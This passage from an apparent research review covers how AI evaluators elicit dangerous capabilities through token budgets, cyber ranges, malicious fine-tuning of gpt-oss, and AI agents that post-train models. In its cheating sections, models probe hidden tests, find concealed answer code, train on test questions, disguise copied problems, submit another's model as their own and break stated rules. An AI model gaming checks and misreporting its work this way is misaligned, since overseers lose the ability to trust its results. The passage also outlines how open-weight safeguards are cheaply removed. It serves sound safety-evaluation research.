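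AISI estimates in its July post that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. If b is 1, this corresponds to 1.5 million tokens per human hour, and a test capped at 10 million tokens would run out of budget on tasks that take a human expert more than about 6.7 hours. If b is 0.7, that limit falls to about 4.2 hours. A 40-hour task would need about 49 million tokens if b is 0.7 and 60 million if b is 1.

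That last figure conflicts with AISI's rule of thumb, in which a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. An hour is 60 times as long as a minute, so an exponent of 1 would multiply the tokens by 60, not by about a thousand. For a week's work, the two descriptions give token budgets that differ by a factor of at least 15. AISI says that a fuller account is forthcoming. Until then, testers can rely more on the finding that longer tasks need more tokens than on the specific numbers.

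The choice of tasks may also distort the relationship. The comparison includes only tasks that some agent solved, so it omits tasks that required more tokens than the testers allowed. This would make long tasks seem to need fewer tokens than they do. AISI adds that individual tasks vary widely around the trend, and that it has checked the relationship only in cybersecurity and software.

### Simulated attacks on whole networks

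A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which people practise attack and defence. Ranges are a more realistic test than separate puzzles because an attacker must complete many different steps in sequence. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on two ranges: a 32-step attack on a corporate network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system.

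Performance rose with the logarithm of the computing budget and had not leveled off at 100 million tokens. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59% and required no particular technical skill from the operator. Newer models also did better with the same budget. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps of the corporate attack, while Opus 4.6, released 18 months later, completed 9.8. On the industrial system, even the best models averaged fewer than 1.5 of the 7 steps.

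The number of steps overstates how close the models came to finishing. In the best single run, a model completed 22 of the 32 steps, but AISI estimated that an expert would need only about 6 of the attack's 14 hours for those steps. The other 10 would take about 8 hours, nearly three times as long per step. If the tokens needed for a step increase with the time it takes a human, steady progress through the early steps could slow later on. The human times are also uncertain, as AISI's July estimate for the same range was 20 hours.

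Later results on the corporate network were more mixed. Of the five models McFadyen and colleagues examined, three were still improving at 100 million tokens, while Sonnet 4.5 levelled off at a low score and Anthropic's Mythos Preview at a high one. Mythos Preview, from April 2026, was the first model to complete both of AISI's ranges, so the limited performance in the earlier study did not last long.

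### How much budget is enough

AISI is working on what it calls minimum informative budgets. Testers would find such a budget by raising the token limit until the model stops solving harder tasks. A failure above that budget is better evidence that the model cannot do the task than a failure below it, which may mean only that the model ran out of tokens.

This requires a rule for deciding when a curve is flat. McFadyen and colleagues looked at the last doubling of the budget and called the remaining growth weak if, at the same rate, a tenfold increase would add less than one percentage point. A doubling is about 0.3 of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, so a gain of just over 0.3 points counts as continued growth. On a benchmark with 100 tasks and five attempts at each, two more successes out of 500 during the last doubling would be enough. Luck can therefore affect how any one curve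 is classified, but it is a much less plausible explanation for the finding that all ten models were still improving on the security puzzles.

A more serious weakness is that a curve may flatten because of the scaffold rather than the model. On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, at least 92% of the unsolved attempts without feedback ended because the model kept repeating an answer, not because it ran out of tokens, so a larger budget would have changed almost none of those results. The scaffold had invited the models to try a substantially different approach after each submission, so they may have run out of ideas, or they may have been stuck on an early assumption that a new attempt would have avoided.

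Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) provide direct evidence in *When Agents Slow Down* that how an agent spends its tokens can flatten a curve. They gave four commercial agent systems up to 100 million tokens on each of 14 open-ended problems, such as writing faster code, where every submission receives a numerical score. They then compared the agents' progress with making independent attempts and keeping the best.

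The researchers combined scores from different problems using Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a direct comparison. If one person makes ten times as many independent attempts as another, that person is ten times as likely to have the best result. Spending ten times the budget on independent attempts is therefore worth exactly 400 points on any problem.

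Several agents initially improved faster than this because they built on their earlier work. They later slowed down, and at the largest budgets every agent was below the 400-point rate across all the problems combined. The slowdown came after the agents had summarised their history a few times to make room, so Liu and colleagues regard memory handling as a significant problem.

On a shape-packing puzzle, a model with a budget of 100 million tokens scored 264 points higher when the tokens were divided among three parallel sessions than when they were used in one long session, and 355 points higher than when they were divided among ten short ones. A 264-point lead means the three sessions would produce the better result about 82% of the time. Testers who ran only the long session would have understated what the model could do with that budget.

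Before treating a flat curve as the model's limit, testers can divide the budget differently, change how the agent summarises its history, or restart from its best partial result. If the score rises, the earlier plateau came from the testing procedure.

Irregular has proposed choosing a budget by cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose testers make 100 attempts at each of three budgets. The small budget costs $1 per attempt and produces 2 successes, the medium one costs $4 and produces 16, and the large one costs $10 and produces 25. The cost per success is then $50, $25 and $40 respectively. The medium budget is the most economical, but testers who stopped there would miss nine successes. An attacker who expects to make thousands of dollars from each success would pay for the large budget. Cost per success is therefore better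 for estimating what an attacker can do cheaply than for estimating what is possible.

### When cheating inflates the score

A larger budget also gives a model more opportunity for reward hacking, especially if repeated submissions let it probe the scorer. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had evaluated with the same scaffold. METR counted the model as cheating when it exploited a bug in the test or used a prohibited strategy. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to extract information about hidden tests. In another, it found concealed source code that described the expected answer.

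METR calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

The estimates differ so much because a time horizon depends heavily on the longest tasks, and METR had few attempts on those even before it discarded the cheating attempts. Discarding them left several informative long tasks with no data. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR regards an estimate above 270 hours as well outside the range its tasks can measure, and considers none of the three figures robust.

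Counting cheating as failure is METR's standard method and gives the lowest estimate, but it doesn't prove the model couldn't have done those tasks honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with long tasks it never did. The cheating may still be relevant to a cyber test, since finding and exploiting a software flaw is a hacking skill, but testers need to measure that skill separately. They could also fix the flaws the model exploited and rerun the affected tasks, ideally with clearer instructions, because METR believes the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

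METR had to rely instead on benchmark results that OpenAI measured and supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. From these it concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

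METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents the updated measurements. According to its full title, these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task leading models can handle doubles every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand and deserve less weight than METR's own.

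The new tasks also included some that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Extra computing may help less on these tasks, because neither the model nor a scorer can quickly tell whether a new attempt is better than the last.

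### Using a curve to judge risk

If the successes are genuine and the tasks were not used in the search, each point on a budget curve is a lower bound on what the model can do with that budget. Developers can use the same curve to compare different attackers, such as a hobbyist who can afford one attempt at 2 million tokens and a criminal group that can afford thousands of attempts at 50 million each. They can also see how the risk changes as computing becomes cheaper. If token prices halved, 100 million tokens would cost what 50 million did before. The score of the model in AISI's example would then rise from 30% to about 35% for the same money, if the trend continued.

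Extending the curve is still a guess. The success rate cannot rise by 5 points per doubling forever, and it may stop sooner if the remaining tasks require knowledge that the model lacks. AISI is developing ways to forecast high-budget results from low-budget runs, but says it is an open question whether this can work. Testers could check a forecasting method by hiding the high-budget results of older models and trying to predict them, but a method that passes may not work for newer models, which have tended to gain more from extra tokens.

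Comparisons between models need to use the same range of budgets and the same procedure. Even then, an average can hide losses on individual tasks. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark. A developer who checks only whether the average has risen could miss a dangerous task on which the older model was better.

None of these studies measured capabilities related to biological or chemical weapons, so they give little guidance on how large a budget to use when testing for them. The nearest substitutes are the two knowledge benchmarks, HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam. Longer attempts barely improved scores on HealthBench, but scores on Humanity's Last Exam kept rising well beyond the usual budget.

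## Fine-tuning a model to estimate the worst case

Changing the prompt, scaffold or budget doesn't change a model's weights. When a developer publishes the weights, anyone can download the model and train it further, so testers need to estimate how dangerous it could become after retraining. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tried to estimate this by training versions of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking.

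### Why released weights need a separate test

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can detect and respond to misuse. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Anthropic banned accounts that had used its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development, then used what it found to strengthen its safeguards. An open-weight model can run on the user's own hardware, where its developer can't monitor it, impose new safeguards or take it back.

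*A Few Steps Further*, a 2026 paper on defences against malicious fine-tuning, describes an attacker who holds the model's weights and so controls the training data, objective, algorithm and number of steps. The attacker wants a model that complies with harmful requests and is still generally capable, so a defence can work by preventing either. But according to the paper's full title, such defences erode under continued training. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the molecular biologist Steph Guerra says her team found that removing the safeguards from open-weight models was trivial and cheap.

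How often a model refuses is therefore a poor measure of the risk of an open release. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) says the key flaw in earlier safety reports was that they measured refusals in the released version and ignored how determined attackers might modify it.

Overestimating the danger also has a downside. CBS News reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter in July 2026 urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. The companies argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use.

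### How OpenAI retrained gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI imagined an attacker with technical expertise, a strong system for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialised data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. They assumed the attacker could retrain gpt-oss extensively but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

The second assumption depends more on expertise than on money. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) puts the original training run at 2.1 million hours on H100 chips. The run would cost less than $9.5 million, also a seven-figure sum, at the price of under $4.50 an hour in Wei and colleagues' hacking study. That estimate leaves out staff, data and failed experiments.

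The researchers first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its score on a general science benchmark. They then trained one version on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on capture-the-flag security puzzles. They trained both with the reinforcement learning system that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. They did not retrain the model for AI self-improvement, the third danger OpenAI tracks, because they thought that it was far from dangerous there and that a little more training would not change this.

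For the hacking version, they trained on easier puzzles, used a separate public collection to decide when to stop, and kept the professional-level puzzles for the final measurement. They also blocked websites that contained solutions and saw no cheating through the browser.

### What the retraining added

The main comparison was with o3, a more capable OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" capability threshold. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they would have without it. The researchers used a helpful-only version of o3 for the biology tests.

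| Biology test | Expert baseline | Retrained gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against other open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long written answers | About 20% | Above | Below | No clear difference |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 80% (consensus of experts) | Below | 1 point above | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA (finding errors in published lab procedures) | 54% | Below | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
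| TroubleshootingBench (errors in unpublished procedures) | 36.4% | Below | Below | Clearly above |

Whether the models outperform experts can depend on the baseline. On the multiple-choice test, no model matched the 80% scored by taking the experts' most common answer to each question, but OpenAI reports that every model beat 63%, the score of an individual expert at the 80th percentile. In the model card, o3 ranks first on this test. Wallace's team probably got a different result because they tested a near-final copy of gpt-oss.

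SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the retrained model performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing.

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. The released model scored zero on the long written answers because it refused to answer, and the retrained model passed the expert baseline. An attacker could therefore get much of the gain without a training system like OpenAI's.

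Retraining improved hacking ability much less. The score on professional puzzles rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and remained 3 points below o3's. On five simulated networks, no model succeeded without help. OpenAI ran 30 trials per test, and 30 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 9.5% per attempt at 95% confidence. At that rate, someone with 12 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 70% of the time, so the failures are weaker evidence of inability than they seem. The study and the model card disagree about whether any model succeeded when given hints.

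Wallace and colleagues give several reasons for the small gain. The original model never refused in these tests, so retraining had no refusals to remove. The retrained model did not use its browser in 74% of attempts, and browsing helped in only 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands, misreading tool output and giving up on promising approaches too early. Training on good transcripts from another model and having gpt-oss choose among several next steps worked no better. None of the additional methods added more than 4 points.

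They also estimated how far repetition alone could take the model, using a modified formula for pass@k:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success on one attempt, and α allows for attempts that resemble one another. If α were 0.5, 400 attempts would count as only 20 independent ones. The fitted curve reached 75% on the professional puzzles after 367 attempts. Wallace's team considers that many attempts feasible for an attacker searching downloaded code for flaws, but a deterrent for one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. The figure of 367 is a rough guess. If the curve was fitted to the 16 attempts per puzzle that the model card describes, 367 is more than 20 times as many attempts as the data cover.

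### From the scores to the release

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in either field, even after retraining. Wallace and colleagues say their findings contributed to the decision to release the model, as did evidence that it added little to what other open models could do.

The developer compares the retrained gpt-oss with o3 and reasons that, since o3 is below High and gpt-oss is generally no better than o3, gpt-oss is below High too. This avoids having to convert test scores directly into a level of danger, but the reasoning only holds if o3 is safely below the threshold.

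METR (2025), which reviewed the method for OpenAI, describes o3 as close to High. The model had already exceeded the expert baselines on three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA. The conclusion that o3 was below High therefore depended heavily on ProtocolQA, and an earlier version of that test had overestimated performance before OpenAI corrected it and retested the models. o3 also scored below the experts on the newer TroubleshootingBench, which gives the conclusion some independent support.

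Outsiders can't check how far below High the model was, because OpenAI has not published the scores that would make a model High. It told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but did not share them or the reasons for them. A direct comparison with ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI was already treating as High in biology, would also have helped, but the study's baselines don't include it.

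METR's review was narrow. OpenAI asked for recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. METR made 17 recommendations and considers five of the six most urgent implemented. It considers the sixth, to set clear criteria for High, only partly addressed. OpenAI had to approve METR's account before publication and had METR remove a reference to an earlier draft of the study, though METR says its conclusions did not change.

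### Whether an attacker could do better

The study can claim to approach a worst case only if few attackers have a better training system than OpenAI. This is the stronger-tester argument again, and it was convincing for reinforcement learning in August 2025 because criminals were unlikely to have better methods than the company that had trained the model.

A small gain from a strong training system may mean that the model was near its limit, or that the training was unsuited to the skill. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were fairly small and didn't fully cover the relevant skills. OpenAI could have distinguished between the two explanations with a positive control, by checking whether the same retraining recovered a skill hidden in a copy of gpt-oss. In the experiments on hidden capabilities, reinforcement learning often failed unless the model was first trained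 on demonstrations. Wallace's team used demonstrations only for hacking, and only briefly.

Scaffolds are probably the weakest part of the estimate. The researchers gave the model a terminal and a browser but no system for tracking progress or dividing work among several agents, and they list this as one reason they may have missed the maximum. A scaffold can sometimes fix the hacking failures they describe, including unread output and poor use of time. Turtayev and colleagues greatly improved results on easier puzzles with similar repairs, none of which required a training system. An attacker who trained the model less well but built a better scaffold might therefore do better than OpenAI did. OpenAI says its hacking scores are probably lower bounds, because better scaffolds or elicitation could raise them substantially.

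Reinforcement learning also needs a scorer. Laboratory work has no quick automatic one, so the biology study had to train and test on written substitutes. An attacker faces the same difficulty, so it does not clearly give the attacker an advantage over OpenAI. The substitutes also make the biology scores harder to interpret. Guerra points out in RAND's interview that obtaining information from a model is a small step in a long process, and that the risk of the whole process is very hard to test. A high score may therefore overstate the danger, while a low one may miss forms of help that written questions do not measure.

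An attacker might also restore knowledge that OpenAI had removed. The company filtered hazardous material out of gpt-oss's original training data and roughly halved several biology collections. To see how much this mattered, Wallace's team compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced in this way. After the same training to stop them refusing requests, the two did about equally well on biology. This suggests that putting the data back would bring no quick gain, although the models may differ in other ways.

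People who mean no harm could improve the model more than the study's hypothetical attacker would. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own work and publishes the result. A malicious user could then start from the improved model at no cost. METR says OpenAI did not ask it to consider such cases.

The estimate can also become outdated while the weights stay public, because attackers can apply later training methods to the same model. Many attackers would switch to a newer model instead, though. OpenAI reported that gpt-oss-120b scored 14.9% on Humanity's Last Exam with high reasoning effort and no tools. In July 2026, Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) listed 40.1% for GLM 5.2, another open model, on the text-only questions. The test conditions may not match exactly, but the gap is too large for that to explain all of it.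 Later training methods therefore matter less for gpt-oss than they would if it were still among the best open models.

### Absolute and marginal risk

OpenAI considered both the absolute risk of gpt-oss (how dangerous it could become) and its marginal risk (how much its release would add to the danger from what was already public). A very capable model can add less marginal risk when an equally capable one is already available than a modest model that is the first of its kind.

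To estimate marginal risk, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. On most biology tests, at least one of these models scored close to gpt-oss. The researchers had not retrained the other models or given them the same tools, so they probably underestimated those models' capabilities. Correcting this would make the marginal risk of gpt-oss look smaller, but would also mean that the models already publicly available were more dangerous than the tests showed.

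The answer can change when other models are released, even if the tested model stays the same. OpenAI began by comparing gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, but Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out partway through the testing. OpenAI relied on these two newer models to conclude that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the state of the art.

A series of releases can also reach a dangerous level of capability even if each one passes a test of marginal risk. Suppose the best open model scores 40% on a danger test, the capability threshold is 54%, and each new model scores 3 points more than the last. The fifth release scores 55% and crosses the threshold, although it added no more than the others. Many of these tests have margins of error of several points, so each 3-point increase might be undetectable. Wallace's team warns about this pattern and says developers should also consider absolute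 risk.

The study also uses the helpful-only o3 to represent what an attacker might get from a hosted model by evading its safeguards. Even if gpt-oss, an open model, were only as capable as o3, it would be riskier, because OpenAI can close accounts and improve safeguards for o3 but can't do either for copies of gpt-oss.

### Tests by other developers in 2026

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which covers a programming model with 32 billion weights, does not include tests of malicious fine-tuning. Meta assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models, but says it intends to explore such tests in future. The assumption is hard to reconcile with RAND's finding that removing safeguards is cheap and easy, and it does not account for the possibility that one expert could share a retrained copy with everyone else.

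Meta did make some effort at elicitation. It tried several system prompts, reported the best result for each field, and allowed ten attempts at each hacking task. It then based its conclusion on a comparison of Code World Model with three open models, including gpt-oss-120b. Code World Model solved 10 of the 40 Cybench puzzles, while the others solved between 7 and 11. Meta found the model no more capable than the others on the biology and chemistry tests.

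Refusals may have affected even this comparison. Meta noticed that gpt-oss sometimes described a strategy for a puzzle without carrying it out, and called these replies possible soft refusals. OpenAI had reported that the same model never refused in OpenAI's hacking tests. The model might have been refusing Meta's puzzles or just using tools poorly, and retraining both models not to refuse would have helped Meta tell which.

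Thinking Machines Lab came closer to OpenAI's approach with Inkling, a much larger model released in July 2026. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) reports a fine-tuning study meant to elicit worst-case capabilities and cites OpenAI's work as a framework. The study removed refusals but did not train the model to be better at dangerous tasks, and the company published no scores from it. Four outside organisations also tested the model.

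Removing refusals is probably the more important half for biology, judging by where OpenAI's gains came from, but it is a much weaker test for skills that depend on practice with tools. Thinking Machines Lab also based its decision primarily on marginal risk, concluding that Inkling was unlikely to add much to the danger from existing open models. The lab considered whether features such as image and audio input might make harmful abilities easier to use, which a comparison of scores can miss.

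The company proposes releasing models in stages, with monitored access first, then fine-tuning on the developer's servers, and open weights only if the evidence supports it. The company sells such a fine-tuning service, so it has a commercial interest in the second stage. Staged release would still give developers evidence about what outside users can achieve by retraining a model, while they can still withdraw access.

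The Meta and Thinking Machines Lab releases are too few to establish what developers of open models usually do, but they show how marginal comparisons can build on one another. OpenAI released gpt-oss partly because similar models were already public, and Meta then used gpt-oss as part of the baseline for its own model. Neither Meta nor Thinking Machines Lab published an estimate of how capable its model could become after training for a dangerous task.

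The weights of gpt-oss are public, so researchers can still check OpenAI's estimate. They could retrain the model with current methods and scaffolds, then compare the results with the 2025 scores. OpenAI would need to take part because some of the biology tests are private. A small increase would suggest that a worst-case estimate can hold for at least a year. If the increase were large, developers could use it to set a safety margin for the next estimate.

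## AI agents that carry out the elicitation

In the experiments described so far, people chose the tasks, decided what the search could change and checked the results. If an AI agent could do this work, a small team could test far more before a release. The agent would have to choose tasks, write scaffolds, train the target model and judge the results. Researchers have tested agents on each of these jobs, but they have measured capability gains only on harmless tasks.

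### Training a model in ten hours

In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents can train a model. They gave each agent a base model, trained to continue text but not yet to follow instructions, and asked the agent to raise the model's score on one benchmark. The agent had ten hours, one H100 chip and internet access, but no starter code or training data. It was not allowed to train on the test questions, alter the scoring program or submit a different model. A language model checked for cheating, and any run it flagged received the base model's original score.

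Pairing each of four base models, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, with each of seven benchmarks gave 28 combinations. In March 2026 the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the versions tuned by the models' makers. The average gives more weight to benchmarks on which the makers' tuning added fewer points. *TrainExplorer* (2026), published in November, reports newer results for GPT-5.6 Sol and for its own system.

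| Benchmark | Untrained | Untrained, with worked examples | Opus 4.6 (March) | GPT-5.6 Sol | *TrainExplorer* | Makers' version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 1.5% | 1.7% | 75.9% | 94.4% | 92.0% | 85.0% |
| School mathematics | 20.4% | 45.0% | 41.0% | 69.5% | 78.5% | 87.0% |
| Programming | 12.8% | 31.5% | 24.7% | 64.0% | 59.0% | 71.5% |
| Science | 8.5% | 22.6% | 25.5% | 30.1% | 31.8% | 36.2% |
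| Health advice | 9.5% | 19.1% | 18.8% | 27.4% | 30.9% | 43.3% |
| Competition mathematics | 1.7% | 5.1% | 5.0% | 7.5% | 11.4% | 29.2% |
| Creative writing | 1.3% | 7.2% | 7.8% | 26.4% | 34.7% | 70.2% |
| Weighted average | 7.5% | 18.1% | 23.2% | 36.2% | 39.0% | 51.1% |

The March result is less impressive when compared with the results for worked examples. Base models often fail because they don't put their answers in the required form, and a few examples in the prompt raised their average to 18.1% without any training. Opus 4.6's lead over that figure comes entirely from function calling, which requires a model to write a correctly formed instruction to a piece of software. On most of the other benchmarks, testers could have done about as well by adding examples to the prompt. By November, GPT-5.6 Sol beat the worked examples on all seven benchmarks.

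The versions tuned by the models' makers serve as a positive control, showing that training can bring these base models to at least 51.1%. The best system in the table scored 12 points lower. Part of that gap reflects a smaller compute budget rather than less skill, since makers typically use thousands of chip hours for tuning.

Agents sometimes train a model to a higher score on a single benchmark than its developer did. In the March study, an agent trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's own version. Another small model, SmolLM3-3B, reached 91%, compared with 84% for its developer's version. The developers were tuning for general use, while the agent had one target. An attacker who wants one dangerous skill also has one target, so these single-benchmark results may be more relevant to danger tests than the average across benchmarks.

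Rank and colleagues also list a third win, on science questions, but the difference between 33% and 31% on a 448-question test is within the margin of error. The 89% is also somewhat suspect because it came from GPT-5.1 Codex Max, which repeatedly trained on the test questions for that benchmark, apparently because the public dataset labels them as training data. The cheating check should have caught such runs, but the researchers acknowledge that it can miss some.

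Every agent relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning. Only the Claude agents tried reinforcement learning, and they always did so after a supervised stage, the order that worked best for eliciting deliberately hidden capabilities.

The agents themselves were probably under-elicited. GPT-5.1 Codex Max averaged 19.7% in OpenAI's own scaffold but 7.7% in an open-source one, barely above the untrained models' score. Many agents also stopped well before the ten hours were up, although longer runs tended to score higher. If an agent fails to raise a target's score, testers have to consider whether the agent was under-elicited as well as whether the target has reached its limit.

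### Giving the agent a better procedure

In *AutoTrainess*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave agents fixed procedures for planning, preparing data, training, evaluating and keeping records. On the same benchmarks, this raised the average score from 23.2% to 26.9% for GPT-5.4 and from 12.1% to 19.6% for DeepSeek V4 Flash, a weaker open model. The 3.7-point gain for GPT-5.4 is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation, because Rank's team had tested much the same agent without the procedures and measured 20.2%, 3 points below the 23.2% baseline. The two teams also used different chips.

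The procedure also makes the benchmark less useful as an independent test. After each round, the agent sees 15 benchmark questions with their correct answers and the model's replies, and uses the failures to plan its next training data. Rank's team had flagged Opus 4.6 for similarly generating training data aimed at its failures on particular benchmark questions. Yu and colleagues have the agent screen its data for leaked questions, but the benchmark is still a development set because the agent uses it to guide the search.

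*TrainExplorer* addresses agents' tendency to pick a familiar method and then only adjust it. A planning agent first selects candidate methods from a library of more than 300 research papers. Other agents then change one component at a time, such as the data or the training method, and record the effect. With GLM-5.2 as the underlying model for both, TrainExplorer averaged 39.0% and the standard Claude Code scaffold averaged 31.7%. TrainExplorer changed its training objective or data source between consecutive runs 38% of the time, compared with 9% for Claude Code. In tests on one base model, removing the planning stage lowered the score by 5.3 points, and removing the one-change rule lowered it by 3.6.

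The new system's advantage over GPT-5.6 Sol was less consistent. On SmolLM3-3B, the new system scored 35.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 36.5%, both below the 44.8% scored by the maker's version.

These results are somewhat inflated, because the system submits whichever version scored highest on the benchmark during the search. The researchers ran that version three more times and reported the average. This removes the effect of luck in the model's answers, but the version was still chosen for doing well on those particular questions. On competition mathematics, the best score during the search was 33%, but no base model's final average exceeded 27%. The final averages might have been even lower on new questions.

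### Agents that cheat

Rank's team found 23 violations across five agents. Opus 4.6 accounted for 12 of them, in 84 runs. Some agents loaded the test questions and trained on them directly, while others copied questions into data they labelled synthetic. Opus 4.6 once renamed the functions in copied programming problems, which made the copying harder to spot. After several failed training attempts, Kimi K2.5 submitted the maker's tuned model as its own work.

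An agent can also lose track of a rule. GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted early in one run that it was not allowed to generate training data through OpenAI's paid service, then did so about four and a half hours later. The researchers think the rule was probably no longer in the text the agent could read.

They also suggest that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat. Their results give this limited support, since Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest average and no violations.

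In a test for dangerous capabilities, the benchmark's penalty could make a capable target model look harmless, because a flagged run receives the untrained model's score. Testers would do better to close the loophole and repeat the run, as with the cheating that METR found in GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Training away unwanted behaviour

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), an Anthropic study published in August, made cheating harder. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train small models out of ten failures, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions, and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Most of these are propensities rather than capabilities, but the agents proposed a training method, tested it and tried again, which is the same work that a fine-tuning search requires.

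Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours, with about 30 minutes of training per method. They submitted each trained model to a separate program, which returned its scores on three to five benchmarks without revealing the questions. For each benchmark, the program calculated the fraction of the gap to a perfect score that the training had closed. It combined these fractions using a geometric mean, so a method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scored zero overall. The program also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

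The operating system kept one further benchmark hidden from the agents. For all ten failures, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on this benchmark. The methods selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But when agents optimised for only one benchmark, the gains did not generalise. The same could happen in a search for dangerous capabilities, which is a reason to guide the search with several independently written tests of the same skill.

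Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours to propose a method. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures that the researchers addressed, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to beat it. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher. Chen and colleagues do not treat the results as a direct comparison, because the humans could not test or revise their ideas and the agents' result was the best of about 150 noisy scores.

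Monitoring found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 agent records, and the researchers excluded those records. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. Others concealed a broken rule or built training data that imitated the benchmark. The true rate may be higher, because the monitor that approved the agents' code ran on the same model as the agents and could share their blind spots.

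Anthropic says that its behavioural audits are only proxies for real misbehaviour, and that it did not check whether the improvements persist through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

### Agents that write their own tests

Chen's agents received ready-made benchmarks, whereas *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, November 2026) tested agents that had to write their own. In this study, an agent built another agent for a business task, such as checking invoices or handling airline bookings. The first agent questioned a simulated customer, wrote the scaffold and tested the result on examples it had made up. The researchers then scored the finished agent on unseen cases.

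The agents' tests were too easy. In 65% of 132 attempts, the product reached a nearly perfect score on its builder's test, typically by the second or third round. The tests were also small, with a median of 7.5 examples. A product that succeeds 85% of the time would get all of seven examples right about a third of the time, and its builder would see no failures to fix.

The scores Claude Opus 4.8 gave itself usually moved in the right direction but greatly exaggerated its progress. In the 13 attempts where its own test left room for improvement after the first round, its self-assigned score rose by an average of 16.9 points, while the score on unseen cases rose by 3.2. When both scores changed, they moved in the same direction 10 times out of 11.

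Telling agents to improve their products in this way had no detectable effect on the final score for any of the three models compared. For Claude Opus 5, the estimated effect was a loss of 9.4 points in the researchers' scaffold and a gain of 2.9 in Claude Code. The Claude Code estimate is compatible with anything from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 10, so self-optimisation may still help somewhat, but testers can't rely on it.

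When evaluating dangerous capabilities, an agent that scores 99% on an easy test it wrote itself will probably stop searching. Testers could then mistake that score for the target model's limit, when the test was too easy to measure it. For now, it seems safer for people to write the development set and let agents use it in their search.

Srivastava and colleagues also had two people attempt each task, with Claude Code as an assistant. The better of the two beat Opus 4.8's average product on six of the seven tasks. People got 83% of the relevant requirements out of the simulated customer, compared with 65% for the best model. Two people per task is a small sample, but the results suggest that a person working with an agent does better than an agent working alone.

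### Searching for capabilities nobody thought to test

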